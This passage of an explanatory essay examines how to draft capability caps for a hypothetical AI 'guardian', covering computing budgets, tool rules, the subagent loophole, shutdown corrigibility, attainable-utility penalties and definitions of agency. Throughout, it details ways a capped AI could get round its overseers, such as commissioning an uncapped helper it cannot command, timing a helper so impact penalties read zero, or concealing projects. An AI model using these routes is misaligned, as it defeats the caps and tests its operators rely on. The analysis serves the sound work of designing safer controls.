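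Failure within a budget is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. An overseer who saw a guardian fail five times at a dangerous task should be cautious about concluding that it can't do the task.

### Testing rules for tools and computers

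A list of permitted tools is the simplest rule to write, but it would block some ordinary work and still miss a great deal of self-improvement. If a smuggler kept accounts in an unfamiliar file format, the guardian would need a new program to read them and would have to wait for its operators to approve one. The Darwin Gödel Machine built its other tools from a command line and a file editor, so a list that includes those two in effect permits any program the guardian can write. A list of tools also wouldn't have prevented Astra's gain in the adapter, which came from better handling of its memory.

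Lists work better for outside services, such as satellite-image suppliers and commercial databases, which the guardian can't write for itself. Without a list, the guardian could pay a company to do work that the guardian may not do on its own computers. Under the parity principle, a service that does part of the guardian's work contributes to its capability wherever the service runs. A service that is an AI agent needs further rules.

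Drafters might instead forbid the guardian to write reusable code. The guardian then couldn't write a program to compare ten million customs records and run it again the next day. The ban would still permit powerful programs that the guardian used once and discarded. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, and it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against the game. A guardian that can write such tools quickly loses little by rewriting them each time. It can also keep a procedure in plain English and follow it like a program.

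Classifying programs by what they work on is more useful. A program that reads customs records works on the case, while one that decides what goes into the model's prompt, stores its reasoning or chooses the best of its 50 answers changes how the guardian itself works. The guardian often needs to write programs of the first kind, and its reference copy could have written them too. The guardian can leave changes to the software around its model to the operators. Some programs will be hard to classify. One that summarises customs records, for example, also affects what the model reads, so the clause should name the prohibited functions.

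A single fixed budget for computing power would limit long reasoning, repeated attempts and parallel copies. But it would also stop the guardian from renting computers to clear a backlog of surveillance footage, or from following five hidden projects that began on the same night. For such emergencies, the makers could set aside a reserve that only the operators could release. Before switching the guardian on, the makers would need to test it with the whole reserve, so that their findings covered its strongest form.

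More efficient code lets a system do more without exceeding its computing budget. Suppose the guardian's budget allows ten attempts at a cipher, and it rewrites its software so that each attempt takes a fifth of the computing power. It can now make 50 attempts on the same hardware, which by the earlier calculation raises its chance of success from 40 to 92 per cent. Savings of this size are realistic. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an experiment in which researchers developing AI reviewers of scientific papers gave part of the work to an open model. The results came close to those of a more expensive model alone, and the cost of tokens for the search fell by a factor of about 13. A budget therefore has to be combined with a ban on changing the software that runs the model, and with tests that would reveal any remaining gain in efficiency.

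A budget set in dollars can also be exceeded unnoticed if it relies on the wrong prices. Epoch set a $300 limit on each attempt before OpenAI had published Astra's prices, and it calculated spending at an older model's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom later found that attempts that reached the limit had cost between $545 and $572. They recalculated the costs and removed one solution from the benchmark score because it had cost $405. A guardian's overseers can't undo a completed operation by correcting the accounts afterwards. A budget counted in arithmetic operations doesn't depend on prices, and faster chips can't enlarge it unnoticed.

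A limit on total copies would address the group of 50 copies directly. But a limit of 100 would prevent the guardian from assigning one copy to each of 300 suspected sites. It would also not restrict a single copy that runs 50 times as fast or makes 50 attempts in turn. If all copies share one computing budget, that budget covers all of these cases, so a separate limit on copies adds little. Testing all the copies together covers what they can gain by cooperating.

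### The clause with limits on tools and computing power

The revised clause combines a shared computing allowance with a ban on altering the software that runs the model. The allowance applies at all times, so the guardian can't exceed it between tests. The clause keeps the previous version's rules on what the guardian may learn and what it must delete when it closes a case.

> No part of the guardian may raise the guardian's capability above that of its reference copy by more than the permitted margin. The tests of capability use invented cases. All the guardian's copies take them together, with every tool and computer they can use and everything they have kept in memory. The reference copy, which may also run as many copies, takes them with only the tools and memory it had when the makers first switched it on or the operators last upgraded it, and with the full computing allowance and reserve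 set at that time. All the guardian's copies and programs together must stay within the computing allowance, a number of operations per day, at all times, wherever they run and whoever pays. Only the operators may release the reserve, and only for a named case. The guardian may use only the outside services that the operators have listed. While working on a case, it may write programs to handle the evidence, but it must delete them when it closes the case. It may not write or change any program that runs its model, assembles its prompts, manages its memory or chooses among its answers. Only the operators may add a permanent tool, and they must treat this as an upgrade.

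## The subagent loophole

The rules on tools and computing power already cover some helpers. If the guardian writes a helper program, runs it and gives it orders, the helper shares the guardian's computing allowance and counts as a tool when the guardian is tested. But suppose the guardian designs a stronger AI system, passes the design to an outside company to train and run, and never contacts the result. The new system is not a copy of the guardian, a version built to replace it or a tool it can use, so the guardian gets its usual score at its next test.

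A *subagent* is a helper agent that a system creates or commissions and that pursues a goal on its own. The *subagent loophole* is the gap left when a rule binds a system but not its subagents.

### A helper worth building

Suppose a guardian's goal is that nobody completes a dangerous project in the next ten years. The guardian is under a cap and has a 0.6 probability of reaching this goal. It knows how to build an uncapped helper that would reach the same goal with probability 0.95. Building the helper uses time and money that the guardian values at 0.1.

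| Option | Probability of success | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone under the cap | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Build an uncapped helper | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The guardian does better by building the helper, and would do so at any cost below 0.35. This doesn't break the rule "You must not become more capable", because the guardian is exactly as capable as before. The rule is *indexical*, meaning that it refers to "you", the system bound by it, and not to a state of the world. The guardian's goal is about the world, so it can be met regardless of which system does the work.

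The calculation assumes that the guardian can build a helper stronger than itself. This is easier than it sounds, because a cap may hold the guardian well below the level of what it knows how to build. The calculation also assumes that the helper will pursue the guardian's goal, which the guardian may have reason to doubt.

### Satisficers and maximisers

Making the guardian less ambitious may not make it safer. A *maximiser* always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, while a *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that a satisficer can easily become a maximiser.

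His satisficer values paperclips and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. Armstrong compares the utility U that it can expect in two situations:

E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

The inequality holds because a maximiser always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes chooses another. So if a satisficer has a plan that would meet the target, a maximiser in its place would do at least as well. If the plan is complicated and becoming a maximiser is simple, the satisficer can meet the target more easily by becoming one.

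A commenter, BruceyB, gave a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, whose target is also 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, but gets 10 if she refuses them. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

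If the rules forbade Sally to rewrite herself, she could meet the same target by sending a maximiser to play in her place. Armstrong's inequality requires only that a maximiser exists, and another commenter on the post noted that a satisficer that can't modify its own code could build one. A third commenter warned that such a "minion" might continue after the satisficer was satisfied.

Under this argument, a satisficer may build a maximiser but doesn't have to. A guardian that reaches 0.6 working alone needs the helper to meet a target of 0.8, but not a target of 0.5. Several commenters objected to Armstrong's definition. An agent could instead value each paperclip up to the ninth and none after that, and a helper that gambled everything on a tiny chance of a vast number of paperclips would then serve it poorly. This would make the helper less reckless, but a guardian with limited ambitions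 could still choose one more capable than itself.

### Shutdown commands and new subsystems

The same gap appears in research on switching AI systems off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they study a simplified case in which the correction is a shutdown button. They list five requirements for the agent's utility function:

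1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to get the button pressed.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

Their most promising candidate uses a technique of Armstrong's called *utility indifference*. Let U_N measure success at the normal task and U_S measure how well the agent shuts down. The combined utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does. The correction f depends on the agent's first action:

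f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

With this correction the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't spend anything to change the probability. But the correction also removes its reason to care about requirement 4. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It can write software that brings the machines to a safe halt on command, or slightly cheaper software that ignores the command. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

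| Software | U_N | U_S | f | Total if pressed | Total if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |

The loss of 1,000 from runaway machinery appears in U_S and, with the opposite sign, in f, so it cancels and the agent chooses the cheaper software. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however large the harm. The agent does shut down when told to, but it has no incentive to ensure that the things it builds do the same.

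They trace the failure to a conflict between requirements 4 and 5, since an agent that pursues its normal task exactly as if there were no button has no resources to spare for preserving the button's effect. Ordering it to put preserving shutdown above everything else would also go wrong, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They are also sceptical of adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, since the agent would still have a reason to look for ways round it.

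Later work treats the fourth requirement differently. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps it in its definition of corrigibility, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) places the preservation of safety measures outside its scope. Hudson's method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lets an agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, rewards it as if it had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Hudson calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition takes as given the set of actions that create agents without this property, so a guardian's makers would have to identify those actions themselves, which would be much of their work.

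The loophole is a bigger problem for a cap than for a shutdown rule. The agent on the building site is indifferent to whether its machines obey, so it would write the safe software if doing so required nothing extra. A capped guardian, however, has a reason to leave the cap out of its helper, because the cap would limit the ability that makes the helper useful.

### What counts as a subagent

A rule that tries to close the loophole by forbidding subagents has to define them. In a September 2015 post titled *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argued that a powerful subagent is useful for a great many goals, and that an imperfect definition would lead the AI to build something that falls just outside it.

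*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an example of one part of the difficulty. An agent can reach a distant button by sending a robot or by setting a boulder rolling. To judge the robot's power, an overseer would ask what it could do if it chose to turn aside. This question makes no sense for the boulder, because momentum fixes its path. But a robot with a fixed program can't turn aside either, so it is hard to say why the two should be treated differently.

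A rule might avoid needing a definition by measuring the agent's power directly. If building a helper made the agent more powerful, the measurement would rise, whatever anyone called the helper.

### The attainable utility penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure of this kind. Their aim was to limit the damage from a badly specified goal, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment. An agent that gains power can usually achieve many unrelated goals more easily, and one that breaks things can usually achieve fewer. The measure therefore tracks how well the agent *could* achieve a set of auxiliary goals that nobody has asked it to pursue:

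PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

- s is the current state of the world, and a is the action that the agent is considering.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step.
- Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did whatever was best for goal i. Later rewards count for less.
- The vertical bars take the size of the difference, so the agent pays for losing ability as well as for gaining it.

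The agent then maximises its normal reward R minus a scaled penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so the result doesn't depend on the units of reward. The designers choose λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious. Suppose an idle agent could expect 3 and 1 on two auxiliary goals, and an action would change these to 5 and 0.5 and earn a normal reward of 1. The penalty is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the scale is 3 + 1 = 4. With λ = 0.67, the agent's adjusted reward is 1 − 0.67 × 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.58.

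Turner and colleagues penalised gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so escaping would greatly increase its ability. A penalty on losses alone would not deter escape. In five small grid worlds, the planning version of their agent avoided the unwanted behaviour every time, even though its auxiliary goals were random. A version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch.

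This is probably the closest formal counterpart to "You must not become more capable". It doesn't depend on a list of forbidden methods, so retraining, new tools and extra computers would all be penalized if they increased what the agent could achieve. But the penalty is indexical, because every Q_i measures what *this agent* could achieve.

### The agent that builds a helper and then does nothing

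*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a grid world in which the penalty first works and then fails. A robot stands at one end of a very long corridor and is rewarded for getting a robot onto a blue button at the other end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that steps into one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

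To discourage this, the designers add one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The robot's ability to achieve that goal depends on its distance from the nearest teleporter. Suppose a reward is worth 1 and loses a tenth of its value with each turn of delay. From two moves away, the robot needs three turns to reach the red button, so the goal is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. From one move away, it is worth 0.9², or 0.81, and the robot is penalized for the difference. The penalty also applies if it moves further away. With a large enough λ, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, and reaches the blue button without gaining any power.

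Then Armstrong leaves some spare parts within reach of the robot, and events take a different course:

1. The robot stays where it is and assembles a second robot beside it. Its own best route to the red button is still two moves and a jump, so its measured ability doesn't change and it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to get to the blue button and switches it on.
3. The first robot does nothing from then on. Its action is ∅, so the penalty compares Q(s, ∅) with itself, and the difference is zero.
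4. The second robot walks into a teleporter, becomes very powerful and jumps to the blue button.

This plan beats the zigzag walk if building the helper takes at least three fewer turns than walking. Once the helper is built, nothing it does can produce a penalty, because the first robot always does exactly what the penalty compares its behavior with.

Switching on a powerful helper should raise what the first robot could achieve, and so raise its penalty. In his fuller account, Armstrong avoids this with a short delay. The first robot programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. The penalty measures what the first robot could achieve if it set off for the red button at once. In that case the helper would still be idle when the robot arrived, so it doesn't affect the penalty. The first robot never actually sets off, and the helper can do anything once the two turns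 are over.

The example generously assumes that the robot can program its helper in any way it likes, and that the robot receives the reward when *any* robot stands on the blue button. Armstrong replied to a commenter that if the robot had to be there in person, the helper could carry it. The second assumption fits a guardian, whose goal is met whether it or a helper stops a dangerous project. The first is harder to meet in practice, but a guardian that can outwit people in hidden laboratories is likely to program well too.

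### Floors, ceilings and fixed levels

Part of the trouble comes from comparing each action with one step of doing nothing. Designers could instead compare the present with how the world would be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues had rejected this baseline because it creates odd incentives. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back, so that the vase breaks as it would have without the robot. But with this baseline, the agent's earlier actions still count against it when it does nothing.

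Armstrong worked through this baseline as well, and found that the effect of a subagent depends on the direction of the rule:

| Rule | Does a subagent undermine it? |
|---|---|
| Preserve your ability to do X | No |
| Never have the ability to do X | Yes, strongly |
| Keep your ability to do X constant | It lets the ability rise but not fall |

An agent and its helper, working together, can do at least as much as the agent can do while the helper follows its program. Suppose a rule requires the agent to keep a planning score of at least 40. If the agent meets this floor, the pair can also score at least 40, so the rule protects the ability of both. Now suppose 40 is a ceiling instead. An agent that can score only 40 satisfies the rule even if the pair could score 90.

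Armstrong illustrates the floor with a helper that has no legs. The agent could give its legs to the helper, but then it couldn't reach the red button and would be penalised for losing that ability. It could avoid the loss by keeping the helper obedient, because it could still send the helper to press the button. For this reason Armstrong thinks subagents do much less harm to *relative reachability*, an earlier measure that penalises an agent for losing access to possible states of the world.

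Under a ceiling, the agent must instead give up control. In one of Armstrong's grid worlds, the agent must take a long detour because the short route passes close to the red button. Its helper can take the short route without a penalty, even when it is right beside the button, because the penalty depends on how soon the *agent* could get the button pressed. If the helper would obey a shout of "Go south!", the agent could get the button pressed in one turn, and its measured power would jump. The helper therefore avoids the penalty only if it would refuse that order.

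A rule that fixes an ability at a constant level sets both a minimum and a maximum. The agent can satisfy both by building a helper that can restore its ability to the required level but can't be ordered to raise it any higher. Armstrong compares this to spending your cash but keeping a bank card, so that you carry little money but can get more whenever you need it.

A cap on a guardian is a ceiling, the kind of rule that subagents undermine most. It also encourages the guardian to build and release the most worrying kind of helper, one it can't command, because an obedient helper would count as one of the guardian's tools and raise the test score that the cap limits.

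The helper in Armstrong's grid worlds is still sometimes constrained. If it pressed the red button, or came close enough to make pressing it certain, the penalty would register that. The ban on having the power to do X has weakened into a ban on doing X. A cap based on test scores doesn't impose even this restriction, because nothing the helper does in the world changes the guardian's test scores.

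At the extreme, Armstrong describes a "sub"agent that surrounds the original. The original agent sits in a box inside a powerful machine, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The penalty applies to the agent in the box, and the machine around it is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions. He also shows that the agent may not need a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own options. For example, a robot can walk right beside the red button if it makes itself unable to turn towards the button while walking.

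### Penalising the agent's own goal

Alexander Turner replied to these examples in February 2020 by changing what the penalty measures. The loophole works because the agent has a main goal and auxiliary goals, and a subagent can advance the main goal while holding the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary ones steady. Turner gives the example of an agent whose auxiliary goal is survival. It could build a machine that watches its behaviour and intervenes whenever it tries to survive longer than it originally could, so that its measured power would stay the same while its real power grew.

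Turner's remedy is to use the agent's own goal R as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to get better at achieving R, so the penalty should apply to that improvement. A subagent that kept this ability low would also stop the agent from achieving R, so the agent would have no reason to build it.

The first version of the new penalty would have charged the agent for doing its job, because every reward it earned counted as a gain. After several corrections, Turner arrived at this formula:

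penalty = λ × max(V_R after a − V_R after ∅, 0) ÷ (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

V_R is the most reward the agent could expect from the next step onwards, so the agent is penalized only for gains in ability, not for reward it collects immediately. The denominator is what the agent would lose by pausing for one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty large even when an already powerful agent makes a small gain.

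This answers the versions of the example in which a helper keeps the agent's score on some unrelated goal constant. It also covers the simple case in which the agent builds a helper step by step and each step brings the goal nearer than pausing would. It doesn't answer the versions that end with the agent doing nothing, because the two values of V_R are then identical, so it doesn't seem to answer the corridor example. The first robot could already reach the blue button in three turns by teleporting there, so a helper standing beside it doesn't increase V_R, and after that the robot is idle.

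Armstrong also found a way around the new formula for the building stage, and Turner published the workaround alongside the formula. Suppose the helper takes N turns to build. The agent programs it to restrain the agent for one turn before pursuing R if it is finished on time, but to start on R immediately if the agent pauses and finishes a turn late. The agent gets the same expected reward either way, so a step of building is worth no more than a pause, and the penalty is zero at every step.

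Turner's reply therefore needs a measure of inaction that the agent can't manipulate, and Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong that this is still missing. The reply also assumes that the designers can write down the agent's goal, that catastrophes come from agents gaining power, and that it is safe to let the agent collect immediate reward without limit. The first assumption is difficult to meet for a guardian built from a language model, because its goals come from training and not from a formula. Turner was fairly optimistic, since people had declared the approach doomed before and the problems had turned out to be fixable design choices. But he conceded that the subagent loophole had survived all his other improvements, which is some evidence that it is harder to fix.

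### Doubts about controlling a stronger helper

A guardian might refuse to build a stronger helper for the same reason that people hesitate to build a guardian. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turned this thought into an economic model. In his "jungle" economy, a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. An AI that wants to make paperclips could gain strength only by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. Gans says that the first AI has a control problem if the second meets three conditions:

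- It has different interests.
- It wants more resources than the first AI, and everyone no stronger than the first AI, can supply.
- It is more powerful.

The specialist in his model seeks only power and would return nothing to the paperclip AI that made it. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on.

The result depends heavily on the first condition. Gans assumes that the specialist has a different goal, but a guardian would try to give its helper its own goal. Let r be the probability that it succeeds, and suppose a helper with a different goal achieves nothing useful. The guardian should build the helper if 0.95r − 0.1 > 0.6, which means that r must be above about 0.74. If a helper with a different goal would be a disaster that the guardian values at −1, the condition becomes 0.95r − (1 − r) − 0.1 > 0.6, and r must be above about 0.87.

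The objection has some force, and a cautious guardian would build fewer helpers than the opening calculation suggests. The objection is weakest when the guardian is losing. If a rival has got past its defences and its own chance of success has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, a helper that would merely achieve nothing if disloyal is worth building whenever r is above about 0.21. A narrow helper is also easier to trust than a general one. For example, a program that only breaks ciphers could far exceed the guardian's ceiling for that skill without being able to take anything from the guardian. A guardian that could prove facts about its helper's behaviour, as discussed below, would also have less reason to doubt the helper.

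People can't rely on the guardian's doubts being accurate, either. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that change themselves but don't always choose the best action, and concludes that their alignment with the original goal can deteriorate exponentially, although limited knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. A guardian that builds helpers could make similar mistakes. Guardians that overestimate their control over helpers are the most likely to build them, so the helpers that get built would tend to be less reliable than their makers expected.

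### What is wrong with an indexical cap

A cap can make the loophole more attractive. Suppose the guardian could also retrain itself to succeed with probability 0.95, and retraining subtracts 0.05 from the value of that option. Without a cap, the guardian would choose retraining, worth 0.90, over the helper, worth 0.85. The cap rules out retraining, so the helper becomes its best option. People then face a system as capable as the one they were trying to prevent, but it isn't subject to their tests, computing allowance or limits on learning.

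Measuring the guardian's capability more accurately doesn't fix this. An indexical cap keeps the guardian's own capability at or below a set level, but the danger depends on the capability of every system the guardian brings about, and the guardian can make those systems more capable without becoming more capable itself. The mistake in the rule "No part of the guardian may raise the guardian's capability" is in the words "the guardian's capability", which don't cover any other system.

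## Extending the prohibition to whatever the system creates

Drafters can bring other systems under the prohibition in three ways. A *creation ban* forbids the guardian from creating agents. An *inheritance clause* lets it create them but requires each one to carry the same cap and pass it on. A *world cap* forbids any AI system above the cap, whoever makes it. The creation ban and the inheritance clause both depend on how "agent" and "create" are defined.

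Researchers have never agreed on what "agent" means. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the word "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". Their weaker notion of agency requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and some initiative. A guardian could easily argue that its helper lacks initiative and so is not an agent. Two research groups have proposed more exact tests.

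### Two tests for an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People predict the path of a falling stone from the laws of physics, but they predict an animal's behaviour from what it seems to want. The test compares these two kinds of explanation:

1. An observer records what the system perceives and does.
2. A set of device models, each a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, gives the record a probability, M_d.
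3. A set of agent models, each pursuing some goal more or less competently, gives the same record a probability, M_g.
4. Starting from even odds, the observer calculates the probability that the system is an agent as M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. The method classified a triangle as a device if it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. It classified another triangle as an agent even though that triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

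In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just like something that wants to stop the water. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, which excludes the rock because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

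The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter reverses the cheese's probabilities, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.30. A mouse that learns of the change starts choosing left, so it is an agent.

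The two tests often disagree. Both papers discuss the thermostat, and the other rows of this table apply their reasoning to new cases.

| System | Does a goal predict it better than a device rule? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not by itself |
| Spam filter with frozen weights | Probably | No |
| Script that searches for the shortest patrol route | Borderline | Yes, if it gets an updated map |
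| A coding assistant's helper agents | Yes | Usually, if they can see the results of their actions |

A thermostat is borderline under Orseau and colleagues' test because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test because an installed thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent.

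The spam filter resembles a network that Orseau and colleagues use as an example. The network is part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, and it plays well without looking ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of this network than a list of its weights, just as "it wants to keep junk out of the inbox" is for the filter. But if the "block" command began delivering messages instead, a filter with frozen weights would keep issuing it.

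The patrol script tries thousands of routes on a map and prints the shortest. Its code and its goal are both short, so neither is clearly the better way to describe it. If a channel closes and somebody updates the map, the script prints a different route, which counts as adapting under the definition in *Discovering Agents*.

A coding assistant might start a helper model and tell it to find out why a program crashes. We can predict the helper's commands much better from this goal than from the helper's weights. The weights don't change, but the helper reads the result of each command and tries something else when one fails. A helper that gives a single answer without seeing any results is more like the spam filter.

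### Why a cap can do without the word "agent"

Neither test measures danger. A creation ban based on the definition in *Discovering Agents* would forbid the guardian from writing a harmless patrol script but allow it to train a frozen network that plans break-ins better than any person. Under the test in *Agents and Devices*, a helper could pass as a device by running in circles while inspectors watched, then behaving differently after they left.

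Inspectors could also disagree. Orseau and colleagues describe their result as relative to the observer's background knowledge, and Kenton and colleagues find that theirs depends on which variables the modeller includes. The procedure from Kenton and colleagues also merges two agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot that assists them, into one agent. They regard this as an error to fix in future work. The error would be serious for a creation ban, because a guardian that created a loyal helper with the same goal could claim that it had created no new agent.

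An inheritance clause, which applies the system's own limits to whatever it creates, avoids most of the difficulty of defining "agent" if it covers every program. The developers already have a ceiling for each skill, so they can test a program without deciding whether it is an agent. If the ceiling for planning is 40, a thermostat is allowed and a frozen network that scores 90 is not. The clause also permits weak helper programs, which a ban on creating programs would rule out without improving safety. Helpers that each stay under the ceilings can exceed them when they work together, so the developers have to test them as a group.

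### Five ways to bring a system into existence

Formal work often treats creation as one recognisable act. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the agent has a "spawn" action that starts a new process from given source code, weights or instructions. Hudson suggests that, in the short term, designers could approximate the forbidden acts as training a neural network on a goal that lacks the required property. The method then subtracts a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by such an act. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1.1 would reduce the value of building the uncapped helper from 0.85 to −0.25, below the 0.60 for working alone.

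A guardian can also get a system built without spawning or training anything itself. The table compares two rules for deciding when the guardian has created a system. Under a *but-for rule*, it has done so if the system would not exist without something the guardian did. Under a *foreseeable-contribution rule*, it has done so if it supplied something that went into making the system, whether parts, money, methods or arguments, and could have foreseen that use at the time.

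| What the guardian does | Has it created the system under a but-for rule? | Under a foreseeable-contribution rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the system and starts it | Yes | Yes |
| Supplies the one part that a laboratory lacks | Only if nobody else would have supplied it | Yes, if it could foresee the use |
| Publishes a training method that a laboratory adopts | Only if the laboratory would not have found it anyway | Yes, if it could foresee the use |
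| Pays a contractor to build the system | Only if no other customer would have paid | Yes |
| Persuades a government to build the system | Usually impossible to tell | Yes, if it could foresee the effect |

A guardian could easily evade the but-for rule by supplying a part that two other companies also sell, since the laboratory would have finished without the guardian's help. The rule also covers too much. If the guardian closes a dangerous laboratory, and an engineer who lost her job there starts a company that builds a worse system, the rule would cover that system because it would not exist without the guardian's ordinary work.

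The foreseeable-contribution rule gives better answers in both cases. The guardian's part is in the laboratory's machine, so other suppliers don't matter, and the guardian gave the engineer's company nothing. The rule has to cover parts as well as finished systems. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) illustrates why with an agent that makes petrol cars. The agent's designers penalise it for any cars produced after they order it to stop. A helper that makes only engines never completes a car, so the agent has no reason to give the helper a stop function. If the rule covered only finished systems, a guardian could similarly build every component and leave the assembly to somebody else.

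The legal definition of an agent does not solve the problem of contractors. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives that definition as someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, with the agreement of both. It does not cover a contractor who takes the guardian's money and then runs the new system as he likes. Yet a guardian whose measured power is capped would prefer that arrangement because, as Armstrong showed, a helper it can't command doesn't raise that measure.

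*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* relies on the opposite incentive. Its agents are unsure which subgoals they will have later, so they should want helpers they can stop and redirect. The paper also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than others. Both ideas are plausible for a stop function, which hardly reduces a helper's usefulness. They are much weaker for a cap, because a guardian that needs a strong codebreaker won't buy a weak one just because it is cheaper.

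Persuasion is harder to judge because people hear the guardian's arguments and then decide for themselves. If a human decision always released the guardian from responsibility, it could freely use publications, contractors and governments, which are probably its most practical routes around the prohibition. But counting every influence would leave it able to say very little, since even a public warning that a rival has cut training costs tenfold shows other laboratories that this is possible. It seems best for the guardian to report technical findings only to its operators, who decide what to publish. These reports should not count as contributions, because the operators choose what to train with them.

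People may also carry on after the guardian withdraws. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* gives another example, in which the carmaking agent starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars. If somebody orders the agent to stop, it will probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club or must stop members from starting another with their own money. The paper suggests separating the agent's sphere from other people's with something like property rights. For a guardian, this would mean ending its own contribution and telling the operators about it. If the project is still dangerous without the guardian's money, the guardian would treat it like any other dangerous project.

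The foreseeable-contribution rule needs a standard for what counts as foreseeable. The guardian may have reason to hide what it expected, so an overseer could ask what a competent forecaster with the same information would have expected. The overseer should also judge related acts together, because ten hints that are each too vague to matter may together amount to a design.

### Leaving a useful rival alone

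A guardian might gain a helper by choosing not to intervene. Suppose it finds six hidden projects and stops five. It leaves the sixth alone because that project is building a powerful system to police other laboratories, which would serve the guardian's own goal. The guardian has supplied nothing to the project, so it has not broken the foreseeable-contribution rule.

A but-for rule that included omissions would cover the sixth project, which survives only because the guardian spared it. However, the guardian would also "create" every project it missed through bad luck or lack of computing power. Drafters could limit the rule to deliberate omissions, but an overseer would then have to find out why the guardian didn't act.

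Treating the omission as a failure to do the guardian's job is simpler. The guardian would have to report every project within a day of finding it, and only the operators could decide to leave one alone. The guardian could then keep the sixth project only by concealing it, and concealment is easier to define as a breach than a motive is.

The guardian could still avoid finding the project by searching elsewhere. The operators can make this harder by choosing some of the search areas themselves. If they pick a tenth of all areas at random each month, they have a 72 per cent chance of picking any given area at least once in a year (1 − 0.9¹²). This helps only if the guardian searches those areas properly, so the operators would sometimes have to check its work by other means.

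### A cap on every AI system in the world

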